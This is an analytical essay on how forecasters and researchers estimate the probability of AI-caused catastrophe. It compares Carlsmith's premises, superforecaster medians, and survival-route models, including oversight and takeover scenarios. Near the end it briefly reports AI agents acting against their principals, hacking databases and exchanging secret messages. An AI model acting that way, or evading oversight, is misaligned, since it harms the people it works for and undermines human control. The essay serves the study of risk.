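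The sixth premise matters less for the total, because replacing the superforecasters' 40 percent with Carlsmith's 95 percent would raise the product only to 0.5 percent. But it is odd that the forecasters were so unsure whether the permanent loss of all human power would be an existential catastrophe, and some may have understood the premise differently. Garfinkel had already found it hard to say which futures count as disempowerment. He asked about the world in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where computer emulations of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith replied that it depends on whether the emulations count as human and on how far people intended the change. He considered it something of an edge case if AI systems gained power through a long series of trades that everyone agreed to.

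A forecaster who thinks of such gradual, agreed transfers will give premise 6 a lower probability than one who imagines a violent takeover. She may also give premise 5 a higher probability, since her idea of disempowerment covers more futures. Readers can't tell from the medians which reading each forecaster used.

Discussion between September 2022 and May 2023 seems to have moved the group's medians further from Carlsmith's figures on all six premises, yet its total rose from 0.3 to 1 percent, closer to his 5 percent. The rise in the first median is easy to explain, because OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds and made capable AI look closer. The rise in the total is harder to explain, since the medians for the last three premises all fell. New participants may account for part of it. Some forecasters may also have raised the total directly, out of respect for more worried colleagues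 or because they distrusted the result of multiplying the premises' probabilities.

### Why the medians need not multiply to the total

The final medians multiply to 0.2 percent, but the median total was 1 percent. A group can produce such a gap even if every member multiplies correctly.

Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. Ann gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, Ben gives 0.2 and 0.9, and Cara gives 0.2 to both. Multiplying each person's probabilities gives 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04, so the median result is 0.18. But the median for each premise is 0.2, and multiplying those medians gives 0.04, less than a quarter as much. The results differ without anyone having made a mistake, because Ann and Ben are each low on only one premise, while the medians combine the low figures for both.

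The product of the medians can also be higher than the median of the totals. If Cara gives 0.9 to both premises, and Ann and Ben keep their numbers, the median for each premise is 0.9, and the product is 0.81. The three totals are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.81, so their median is 0.18.

In the superforecasters' first round, the group's medians for the six premises multiply to 0.9 percent. Multiplying each forecaster's own six figures first gives a median of only about 0.14 percent, because most people gave a very low probability to at least one premise, and which premise that was varied between forecasters. The same check on the final round would need the individual forecasts from May 2023, but the public spreadsheet gives only the group's medians for that date. The gap between 0.2 and 1 percent therefore isn't evidence that anyone's forecasts were inconsistent, and it can't be used to measure how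 much the six-step method lowered the answer.

### Each forecaster's own product and total

The first-round spreadsheet allows this comparison for individuals. For 13 of the 21 forecasters, the total they gave equals the product of their own six figures, apart from rounding, so they almost certainly got it by multiplying. Most of the first-round totals are therefore not direct estimates and can't serve as a check on the method.

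Three others gave a range or a verbal answer for the total. Another gave two sets of forecasts, using two definitions of strategic awareness, and the spreadsheet shows only the averages. That leaves four people with a clear mismatch.

| Forecaster | Product of own six figures | Total given |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

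The two forecasters with the largest gaps between their total and the product of their premises may have read the final question as one more conditional step. AI expert 4's total of 5 percent is about 700 times the product, but it is also exactly what this forecaster gave for premise 5. AI expert 9's total of 15 percent also matches that person's figure for premise 5. Another forecaster, who may have read the question the same way, gave a total of "20% or around 0%" after giving 20 percent for premise 6. If these people did read it that way, their totals are not direct judgements of the whole, and the two gaps are not strong evidence that splitting the question lowers the answer.

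Non-expert 1's figures multiply to 2.8 percent, but the forecaster gave a total of 5 percent, the same as Carlsmith's. The forecaster may have added something for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, for which Carlsmith had suggested a percentage point or two. The forecaster may also have been influenced by Carlsmith's headline figure. Non-expert 6 gave a total lower than the product, which is the opposite of what critics of long chains of premises would expect.

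Good Judgment's survey also addressed the multiple-stage fallacy, in which decomposition lowers estimates. It asked forecasters whether the product of their six probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given the same event directly, and in which direction. The spreadsheet has no column for the answers. Based on the totals alone, three of the 21 forecasters were clearly above their own product and one was below, but two of the three may have misread the question.

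The answers would have been hard to interpret anyway. The question came in the final section of the survey, so forecasters had to imagine making a direct estimate when they had already worked through the premises. It also began with an explanation of the concern that many premises bias people towards lower numbers, which may have suggested the expected answer. It would have been better to ask half of the forecasters for the overall probability before they saw any premises.

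### Six percent if AGI arrives

The superforecasters also answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, they gave a median 6 percent chance that by 2200 humanity will have gone extinct or had its future potential drastically curtailed because it lost control of AGI. Their median for AGI arriving by 2070 was 40 percent. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 percent, more than twice the 1 percent they gave for Carlsmith's argument.

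The extra 130 years alone could explain the difference. If AGI arrives in 2065, Carlsmith's question leaves five years for a catastrophe and the AGI question leaves 135. The AGI question also covers any way people might lose control, while Carlsmith's total requires all six of his premises to be true. On the other hand, the 2.4 percent figure excludes every catastrophe from AGI that arrives after 2070. It too was calculated by multiplying medians. A forecaster could hold both views without contradiction, so the higher figure is no evidence that shorter arguments produce higher estimates.

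The same group gave an 80 percent chance of APS systems by 2070 but only 40 percent for AGI. An APS system needs to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, which is less than the AGI requirement of doing everything people can do. Carlsmith accepted that the two figures are compatible but wondered whether the definitions differed enough to justify such a large gap.

Previously published probabilities may also have anchored the forecasters' answers to these questions. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched a competition for arguments that would change its views about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, by Nick Beckstead, then the fund's head, gave his own probabilities for claims worded almost the same as these questions.

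| Claim | Beckstead, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from losing control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 6% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 12% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 60% |

The competition was to use a panel of superforecasters, selected by Good Judgment, to check its judges' decisions, so some participants may well have seen these figures. The match at 60 percent could be a coincidence. Even if participants had seen Beckstead's 15 percent, they still estimated 6 percent, below the 7 percent threshold he had set for a $500,000 prize. His numbers were not independent of Carlsmith's either. He considered Carlsmith's estimates pretty reasonable, though perhaps somewhat low in total, and said that new arguments about the premises would probably change his mind.

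### Low totals without the six premises

The best evidence on whether the method produced the 1 percent comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate project in which superforecasters judged AI risk without Carlsmith's premises. It ran from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how it brought together superforecasters and experts on the various dangers. The 169 participants made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another.

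The superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 3 percent. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the superforecasters' median was 2.1 percent and the experts' was 12 percent. When the superforecasters assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their extinction estimate more than quadrupled but was still low.

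| Group | Carlsmith's six premises, catastrophe by 2070 | Direct question, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.3% alone, 1% after discussion | 0.38% |
| Specialists | About 3% (median of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers) | 3% (AI experts in the tournament) |

Each column compares different people's answers to the same question, and the superforecasters' answers are lower in both. Comparisons along each row are much less reliable because the events differ. The tournament's question excludes futures in which people survive without power, which should lower the answer, and allows thirty more years, which should raise it. So the similar figures don't show that splitting the question into six premises had no effect. But superforecasters had already given low answers when the question wasn't split, so the premises are unlikely to be the main reason for their 1 percent.

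However, some forecasters with strong records give higher estimates. One group of them, Samotsvety Forecasting, put the chance of AGI at around 30 percent within 20 years and around 75 percent by 2100. Good Judgment's superforecasters put it at 12 percent by 2043 and 60 percent by 2100. Most of the Samotsvety forecasters had read Carlsmith's report, and a few are also superforecasters. But some joined through social connections, which the group says tilts it towards effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. A forecaster's social circle may therefore matter as much as their skill.

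Tournament participants could also influence one another. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, a biology expert who took part recalled that on AI questions he "just went with what everyone else was predicting" because he had little to add. Forecasts made this way add no new information. Another participant felt that being asked about around 60 ways humanity might die out was pushing him to take extinction more seriously than he thought it deserved. These are two commenters' recollections, but the pressures they describe would not be visible in a median.

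### What the accuracy results add

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but that both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent from experts. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

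These errors count against the superforecasters' judgement of how fast AI develops, but their probabilities for Carlsmith's first two premises were not the main reason their total was low. If those premises were certain and the later probabilities stayed the same, a total of 1 percent would rise to only 1.4 percent. The superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith on whether people could recover from a trillion-dollar disaster, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

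Faster progress matters more for the AGI question, because the 40 percent chance of arrival by 2070 reduces the risk by more than half. Superforecasters have since raised their estimates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports their median probability as 80 percent that most members of an expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year is 2047. Together these suggest about a 40 percent chance by 2047, the same chance Good Judgment's superforecasters had given for 2070. The comparison is rough because the definitions of AGI differ.

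The results also do little to help choose between the two groups' views of the long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of existential risk. Individual forecasters also did worse than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting against dramatic change scores well on questions like these, but the dispute is about whether it also works for AI over fifty years, which no tournament has tested.

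### Why Carlsmith changed his mind only a little

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after the Good Judgment results, because the written arguments he had read didn't change his view much. He was also unsure how much to defer to numbers alone on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a record. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider AI less dangerous than he does. He was especially reluctant to defer on premise 6, which he regards as largely a question of ethics.

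The allowance Carlsmith had already made is a good reason for a small update. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, lower ones have to reduce it, but only slightly if he expected them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he had started at 10 percent, had seen an 80 percent chance that the superforecasters would come out lower than him, and would have moved to 14 percent if they had come out higher. To be consistent, he should then fall to 9 percent when they come out lower, because 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10. Carlsmith thought he would have expected lower figures, but he hadn't written down a forecast beforehand, so nobody can check how surprised he should have been.

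His point about the written arguments is weaker, as he partly recognised. Superforecasters may use the same considerations as everyone else but weigh them better, which would affect their estimates without producing new arguments for him to read.

He also took the two projects together as evidence that superforecasters give lower figures than he does even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. A tournament participant disputed this, replying that his subgroup had barely argued at all. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten said that only about a third of his group took part in the discussion. This commenter also believed that the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster, though he didn't think he was one. Another agreed that the AI debate was shallow but blamed the worried side, most of whom, he thought, had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

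These complaints apply less to Good Judgment's 21 reviewers, who were given a long report and each wrote a review of it. The complaints do weaken the tournament as a test of whether argument can bring the two sides together. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander recounts that the organisers had hoped experts and superforecasters would converge once they talked to each other, but the two groups did not.

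The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group that focused on AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that in April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The commenter who had blamed the worried side also took part, and said the organisers put much more effort this time into finding out why the two camps disagreed.

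## Models that break down survival instead of catastrophe

Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog both multiplied the probabilities of the things that have to go wrong before AI can permanently defeat humanity. A forecaster can instead list what has to go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires everything on the list, multiplying those probabilities gives the chance of survival, so moderate probabilities for each item make catastrophe look likely.

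### Soares's three conditions

In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares supposed that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem turns out to be pretty easy, and the research culture is competent and takes alignment seriously. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent. Multiplying them gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival and a 77.5 percent chance of catastrophe.

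None of the three figures is below 50 percent, yet together they imply a chance of catastrophe about 15 times Carlsmith's 5 percent. Soares worried that Carlsmith's answer came mainly from his choice to list requirements for catastrophe rather than survival. He said the example's figures weren't his own, though they imply almost exactly the 77 percent chance of catastrophe he had given for Carlsmith's three premises. That may be a coincidence, or he may have had his own total in mind when he made up the example.

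Carlsmith found the example helpful but objected that survival doesn't strictly require all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy problem. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose humanity certainly survives if all three conditions hold, and survives with probability *s* if at least one is missing. Then

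P(survival) = 22.5% + 77.5% × *s*.

If *s* is 10 percent, the chance of survival is 30 percent, and if *s* is 50 percent, it is 61 percent. To reach Carlsmith's 95 percent, *s* would have to be about 94 percent. Someone who accepts both the figures in the example and Carlsmith's total must believe that humanity would very probably survive even without the three conditions.

The 2070 deadline is one reason *s* can't be tiny. Humanity can survive AI until then because nobody has built APS systems. Carlsmith gives this a 35 percent chance, which is already more than 22.5 percent, and it doesn't require alignment to be easy or researchers to be competent. Soares's list makes more sense for futures in which such systems are built.

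Carlsmith was also unsure what it would mean to give a probability to the claim that humanity needs all three conditions. Someone who gives it 80 percent seems to be estimating what they would conclude after more thought, and Carlsmith dislikes assigning probabilities to his own probabilities. Estimating *s* avoids this problem because survival with a condition missing is an event that either happens or doesn't.

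### Why Carlsmith's survival versions can't test this

The survival, or "positive", versions in Carlsmith's appendix use the same premises as the versions about catastrophe, which is why each pair of totals adds up to 100 percent. Call the probabilities of his three premises *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, each assuming that the earlier premises hold. Humanity survives if the first premise is false, if the first is true and the second false, or if the first two are true and the third false. Adding up these cases gives

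P(survival) = (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃) = 1 − *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃.

The middle terms cancel, leaving one minus the chance of catastrophe. With Carlsmith's 65, 35 and 20 percent, the three cases contribute 35, 42.25 and 18.2 percentage points, which add up to 95.45 percent and leave 4.55 percent for catastrophe. The terms cancel whatever the probabilities are, so we can't tell from the positive versions whether listing the requirements for catastrophe lowered his estimate.

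Carlsmith wrote the positively worded premises mainly because he thought people might see scepticism as a virtue and so give a low probability to any claim. A new reader with this habit might give 40 percent to each of three claims. If the claims are the premises for catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent. If each claim instead denies one of those premises, the reader is in effect giving each premise 60 percent, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 21.6 percent. The positive wording could expose this habit if it were given to people who had never seen the original.

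It can't resolve Soares's complaint about the number of steps, because a reader who assigns each of the three claims a 50 percent probability gets 12.5 percent under either wording.

### Is 95 percent too confident?

Without changing the premises, one reader of the draft report restated its 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 as 95 percent confidence that catastrophe won't happen, which struck him as far too confident. He argued that if a catastrophe really is coming, a long and careful study shouldn't end up about 94 percent sure that it isn't.

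He also gave a good counterexample. If an urn holds equal numbers of balls in seventeen colours, one of them magenta, the chance that the next ball won't be magenta is 94 percent, and a person can work that out while knowing almost nothing else about the urn. Someone can therefore be confident that an event won't happen because they see it as one possibility among many. A person who sees only two outcomes for advanced AI, control or loss of control, will start much nearer to 50 percent.

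Carlsmith replied that the high confidence was a weak objection on its own, and that people have to examine the arguments. He was right that restating a 5 percent chance of catastrophe as a 95 percent chance of survival adds no information. Restating it is still useful for someone who finds 5 percent reasonable and 95 percent absurd, because at least one of those reactions must be wrong.

### Lifland and the lasting safe state

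Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, had a deeper objection to the report's framing. Carlsmith asks how people might avoid a catastrophe, and Lifland thought he should ask how they might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely and stays that way. Players of strategy board games often aim for a similar state, a position from which they feel confident of winning. For AI, this might mean that the major developers have agreed to slow down, safer systems help police dangerous ones, and alignment research has advanced a long way.

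In principle, both questions can lead to the same estimate. But Lifland expected Carlsmith's framing to push estimates down, because it encourages readers to imagine one or a few particular AI systems and ask whether they will disempower humanity. The world stays safe only if no developer ever deploys such a system. Suppose there are ten developers, each with a 90 percent chance of never doing so. If their chances are independent, the chance that all ten refrain is 35 percent. If they all use the same methods and succeed or fail together, it is 90 percent. An estimator who pictures a single careful company may miss this difference.

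With so many developers to restrain, Lifland thought, a premise such as "somebody deploys a dangerous system" may deserve a very high probability.

Carlsmith replied that a focus on reaching a near-ideal future would cover too much, including misuse of obedient AI systems, mediocre futures without any obvious disaster, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that his report could say more about the need for a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity. Lifland accepted that other dangers were outside the report's scope, but said a state can be stable without being ideal.

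The two framings also differ on timing. If humanity reached 2070 in an uneasy truce with its AI systems and then lost control in 2080, Carlsmith's total would count this as survival, but Lifland's question would count it as a failure to reach safety. An estimate based on safe states should therefore show more risk even if the framing doesn't affect anyone's judgement.

Lifland's figures for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 30 percent. He predicted that his figure for any existential catastrophe caused by AI, whether or not it fitted the premises, would be about 35 to 40 percent. He agreed with Carlsmith about the chance that APS systems become feasible. The other five premises multiply to 46 percent for Lifland and 8 percent for Carlsmith. But Lifland reached 30 percent using the list of premises he was criticising, and he might have reached a different figure by answering the question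 he preferred.

### Four routes to survival

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), built a model around survival from the start. They begin with a simple argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then look for ways in which one of these claims could be false, and find four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
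- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity needs only one of these four routes to work. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, each possibly biased, and stopping at the first heads. Humanity is lost if all four land tails. To show how much the overall chance of survival can vary, they give the routes several sets of probabilities, in which each probability is conditional on the earlier routes having failed.

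| Imagined estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their chances of survival differ by less than a factor of three. A further character, who gives each route between 5 and 25 percent, ends up with a chance of destruction between 32 and 81 percent. (The paper has 24 percent for the lower end, which is a slip.)

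This model breaks down survival, but its arithmetic is like Carlsmith's and unlike that of Soares's example. If any one of several routes would save humanity, catastrophe requires every route to fail, so the probability of catastrophe is again a product. The table of safeguards by Bentham's Bulldog has the same form. An estimator who assigns 50 percent to every item will get a 6.25 percent chance of catastrophe from four alternative routes to survival, but an 87.5 percent chance from three conditions that survival requires. The result depends much more on whether the items are alternatives or requirements than on whether they describe survival or doom.

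A single route can also have its own requirements. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and they stress that small risks build up over such a period. If oversight had a one in a thousand chance of failing fatally each year, it would have only about a 14 percent chance of lasting 2,000 years. An estimator who treats oversight as one safeguard and gives it 50 percent may be forgetting that it has to work every year.

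### Does the starting point change the probabilities?

A list of survival routes may change how people judge each item, even when the arithmetic is the same. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Kate Vredenburgh points out that debates about AI usually start by assuming humanity will survive and ask what could destroy it. Cappelen and colleagues instead start by assuming destruction and ask what could prevent it. They want this to put the burden of proof on people who reject the risk, and they raise difficulties for each route before discussing any probabilities. A reader who has just seen four sets of difficulties may well rate every route lower than someone who hasn't.

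Whether that is a bias depends on how strong the difficulties are. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that the ones about alignment are too weak. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI systems to have goals that conflict with people's goals, but Svarc points out that nation states have conflicting goals too, and this alone gives little reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Svarc adds that a reason to want some power isn't a reason to pursue it whatever the consequences. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that peace between states relies on deterrence, which may not work against systems far more powerful than people. They also say they meant only to show that alignment is less likely to succeed, not to prove that it will fail. If the moderate optimist sided with Svarc and raised the probability of alignment from 50 to 80 percent, the chance of catastrophe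 would fall from 6.25 to 2.5 percent.

Cappelen and colleagues don't choose one row of the table, but they reject the strong optimist's view and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined probability of 80 percent still leaves a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk at 5 percent or below, that person must put the chance that alignment or oversight then works at 75 percent or more. This is a fair demand to make of an optimist, but many people would find both 80 and 75 percent reasonable, and the argument gives them no reason to put the risk above 5 percent.

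The reply to critics also says that these estimates fit well with surveys of AI researchers, and describes the paper's contribution as a method for splitting such estimates into stages. Starting from a survey's total and looking for stages to match it would be back-fitting. Cappelen and colleagues don't say they did this, and their table covers nearly the whole range of possible totals.

### When one route depends on another

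The moderate optimist's 50 percent chance that oversight works is supposed to assume that alignment has already failed. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, doubts that people will make that assumption properly. The best tools for supervising powerful AI will probably be other AI systems, which are useful only if they are aligned. If such tools account for half of the chance that oversight works, that chance drops from 50 to 25 percent once alignment has failed, and the total risk rises from 6.25 to 9.4 percent. Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, which relies on banning research, and gets 10.4 percent.

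These corrections apply only to someone whose 50 percent described oversight in general, and not oversight after alignment has failed.

Trying one route can also hinder another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because no disaster happens, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. Grossi imagines the opposite problem, in which governments cut off research money after a frightening accident, but powerful AI arrives anyway and people understand it less well than they otherwise would have. The chance that oversight works after a ban has failed therefore depends on whether anyone seriously tried to impose one, and a single percentage averages over both cases.

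### An upper limit and a lower limit

A list of survival routes may be incomplete. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung gives the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all misaligned, where none can take over because the others would stop it. People don't control these systems, so this route hardly counts as oversight in the ordinary sense. An estimator who overlooks such a world will give survival too low a probability. Carlsmith's list has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out catastrophes that don't fit his premises.

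Dung concludes that a list of survival routes gives an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe, while a list of the steps to catastrophe gives a lower limit. Estimators should use both. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one estimate is wrong.

Both limits depend on accurate probabilities for the listed items. If Carlsmith's figures for his premises are too high, the true risk may be below 5 percent even though his list is incomplete.

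Adding a fifth route called "other" doesn't fix the upper limit, because nobody knows how likely it is. In Grossi's example, the moderate optimist gives it 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 6.25 to 3.1 percent. If "other" is counted as four separate routes at 50 percent each, the chance falls to 0.39 percent. The estimate falls only because the unknown possibilities are counted differently, since the estimator has learned nothing new about AI.

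Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper limit, and they are happy to add Dung's world as a fifth route. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare the problem to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. A host who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the reasons for staying away. The comparison is too generous to their method, because hosts have seen many guests fail to turn up and know the usual reasons, while nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence. According to a summary of Soares's replies to Carlsmith, most of Soares's hope lies in some surprise he hasn't thought of, which is a route he couldn't list.

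### Comparing the two breakdowns

Two lists must cover the same event before an estimator can compare them. Carlsmith asks about 2070 and counts almost any permanent loss of human power. Cappelen and colleagues ask about thousands of years, and they don't count a future in which AI systems govern but leave people plenty of personal freedom. Carlsmith's 5 percent is therefore not strictly a lower limit for their question.

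Suppose an estimator considers only futures in which APS systems arrive by 2070 and people have had enough time to prepare. She accepts Carlsmith's shorter argument, with a 35 percent chance that alignment is hard and a 20 percent chance that this leads to catastrophe. She therefore puts the chance of survival at 93 percent. She also finds Soares's other two figures reasonable, 75 percent for easy alignment and 60 percent for a competent research culture. If survival requires both, these figures imply only a 45 percent chance of it.

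The two lists give similar chances that alignment isn't hard, 65 and 75 percent. They differ on the 55 percent of futures in which at least one of Soares's conditions is missing. On his list, nobody survives in those futures, while a total survival chance of 93 percent requires survival in about 87 percent of them. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how people would cope with hard alignment or incompetent researchers.

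The comparison also reveals a case that one list left out, in which alignment is easy but the research culture is incompetent. This case makes up 30 percent of these futures. Carlsmith's shorter argument counts no catastrophes there because it requires alignment to be hard, though he had named failure at easy alignment as one of the main ways a catastrophe might fall outside his premises. If she thinks half of the futures in this case end badly, they alone add 15 percentage points to her initial 7 percent chance of catastrophe.

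An estimator can resolve a disagreement like this if it comes from different deadlines, a missing case, or two incompatible answers to the same question. This is much harder if the disagreement depends on survival routes that nobody has thought of, or on how people would respond to a disaster unlike any before. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If the estimator can't find a flaw in either of two conflicting arguments, she has to decide how much to trust each. Trusting the original 7 and 55 percent chances of catastrophe equally gives 31 percent, and trusting the lower figure four times as much gives 17 percent. A headline figure could easily influence her choice of weights, and therefore the result.

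## Liam Robins's eleven claims, 2025 and 2026

Liam Robins has published the same step-by-step model of AI doom twice, each time with his probabilities for the steps. He was studying mathematics at George Washington University when he posted *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025). *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), posted fourteen months later, gives a total more than six times as high. His views on the steps had changed much less, and most of the rise came from a correction for other people's views that he makes after combining the steps.

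The eleven claims come from the "Doom Train," a list by Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and sees a roughly 50 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within our lifetimes. Each claim is a reason not to expect doom, and Shapira argues that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one. Robins estimated the probability that each claim is true, so higher figures mean less risk. All figures in the table are percentages.

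| Claim | 12 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 5 and 6. Development is safe and the pace manageable | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50 | 25 | 25 |
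| 8. Superalignment is a tractable problem | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 9. Once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 10. Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11. AI doomerism is bad epistemology | none | none | none |
| **Inside view of doom** | 30.63 | 37.5 | 42.22 |
| **All things considered** | 2.76 | 3.38 | 17.42 |

Robins took "soon" to mean by 2040. He merged claims 5 and 6 into the single question of whether people could spot a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over. Superalignment is the task of making superintelligent systems do what their creators want. Robins gave claim 11 no number because the difficulty of predicting AI counts equally against people who expect doom and people who don't.

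### Two routes to doom

If doom required all eleven claims to be false, and Robins simply multiplied the chances of each being false, those chances would have to average about 92 percent to give a total of 42 percent. His figures average well below that, and multiplying the chances for his numbered claims gives only 6.6 percent for 2026.

The difference comes from claim 9, which he thinks is 80 percent likely to be true. In a plain product it would cut the risk to a fifth. But it only concerns futures where people have solved superalignment, and a hostile AI can take over without that ever happening. Robins therefore used a flowchart, and his totals match a calculation with two routes. A takeover requires the other claims to be false:

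P(takeover) = 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.99 = 32.9%.

There is also a 46.6 percent chance that superhuman AI arrives but is harmless, good, unambitious or successfully aligned. In a fifth of those futures peace doesn't follow, which adds 9.3 percentage points and brings the total to 42.2 percent. Multiplying the whole list together as a single chain would give less than a sixth of that total. It would treat some steps as necessary when they aren't, which is one of the errors behind the multiple-stage fallacy.

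The figure for claim 9 is among the weakest in the model. Robins said it was "based on nothing but vibes", yet it accounted for 12 of the 31 points in his first inside view. He was thinking of dangers such as a dictator with an obedient superintelligence, or several superintelligences at war. He didn't mind AI systems being in charge as long as people lived well under them, so some futures that Carlsmith would count as catastrophes are acceptable to Robins.

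### How 2.76 became 3.38

The two figures for 2025 come from two versions of one post. Robins published it on 12 June with a total of 2.76 percent, which still appears in the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum. He updated the version on his own blog on 23 June, raising the total to 3.38 percent.

Only claim 7 changed. Robins had split it into three possibilities: that AI has no real goals of its own (2 percent), that its goals fit human interests by default (40 percent), and that its goals conflict with ours but don't lead it to expand (8 percent). In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a debate published in July 2025, Shapira asked him about the change. Robins said he had cut his estimate for alignment by default from 40 to 15 percent after reading an Anthropic paper on agentic misalignment, in which AI agents act against the interests of the people they work for. This lowered claim 7 from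 50 to 25 percent.

A year before the first post, he would have put alignment by default at about 60 percent. Papers by Anthropic and OpenAI on deceptive and misbehaving models then lowered his estimate to 40 percent. His probability for this one part of one claim fell from 60 to 15 percent in about a year, and he named the evidence for each change. Readers can look up those papers and decide whether they justify the change, which they can't do with Carlsmith's 2022 revision.

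Robins also kept alignment by default separate from claim 8, which covers whether a dedicated effort could succeed where the default had failed. He gave the two steps 15 and 20 percent chances of success, which leaves a 68 percent chance that both fail. Bentham's Bulldog's figures for the same steps leave a 9 percent chance. Much of the gap between their models therefore comes from alignment.

### The claims that moved by 2026

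By August 2026 Robins had changed his figures for claims 1, 4 and 5.

Robins cut his probability that AGI won't arrive by 2040 from 15 to 5 percent, citing much better AI agents and AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. This change alone would have raised his inside view from 37.5 to about 42 percent.

Robins halved his estimate for claim 4, that intelligence yields moral goodness, to 15 percent. This change alone would also have raised the inside view to about 42 percent. One reason was that AI systems had become more intelligent but still hacked into other organisations' databases and sent one another secret messages, while admitting that such actions were wrong. Robins called this evidence fairly weak, but he had also become more doubtful that objective moral truths exist. The 2025 debate may have influenced the new figure too. Shapira had argued then that highly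 intelligent psychopaths exist and that humans evolved morality because cooperation pays. Robins replied that he could plausibly be argued down to 20 or even 15 percent, though he wanted to hear from the other side before changing his mind.

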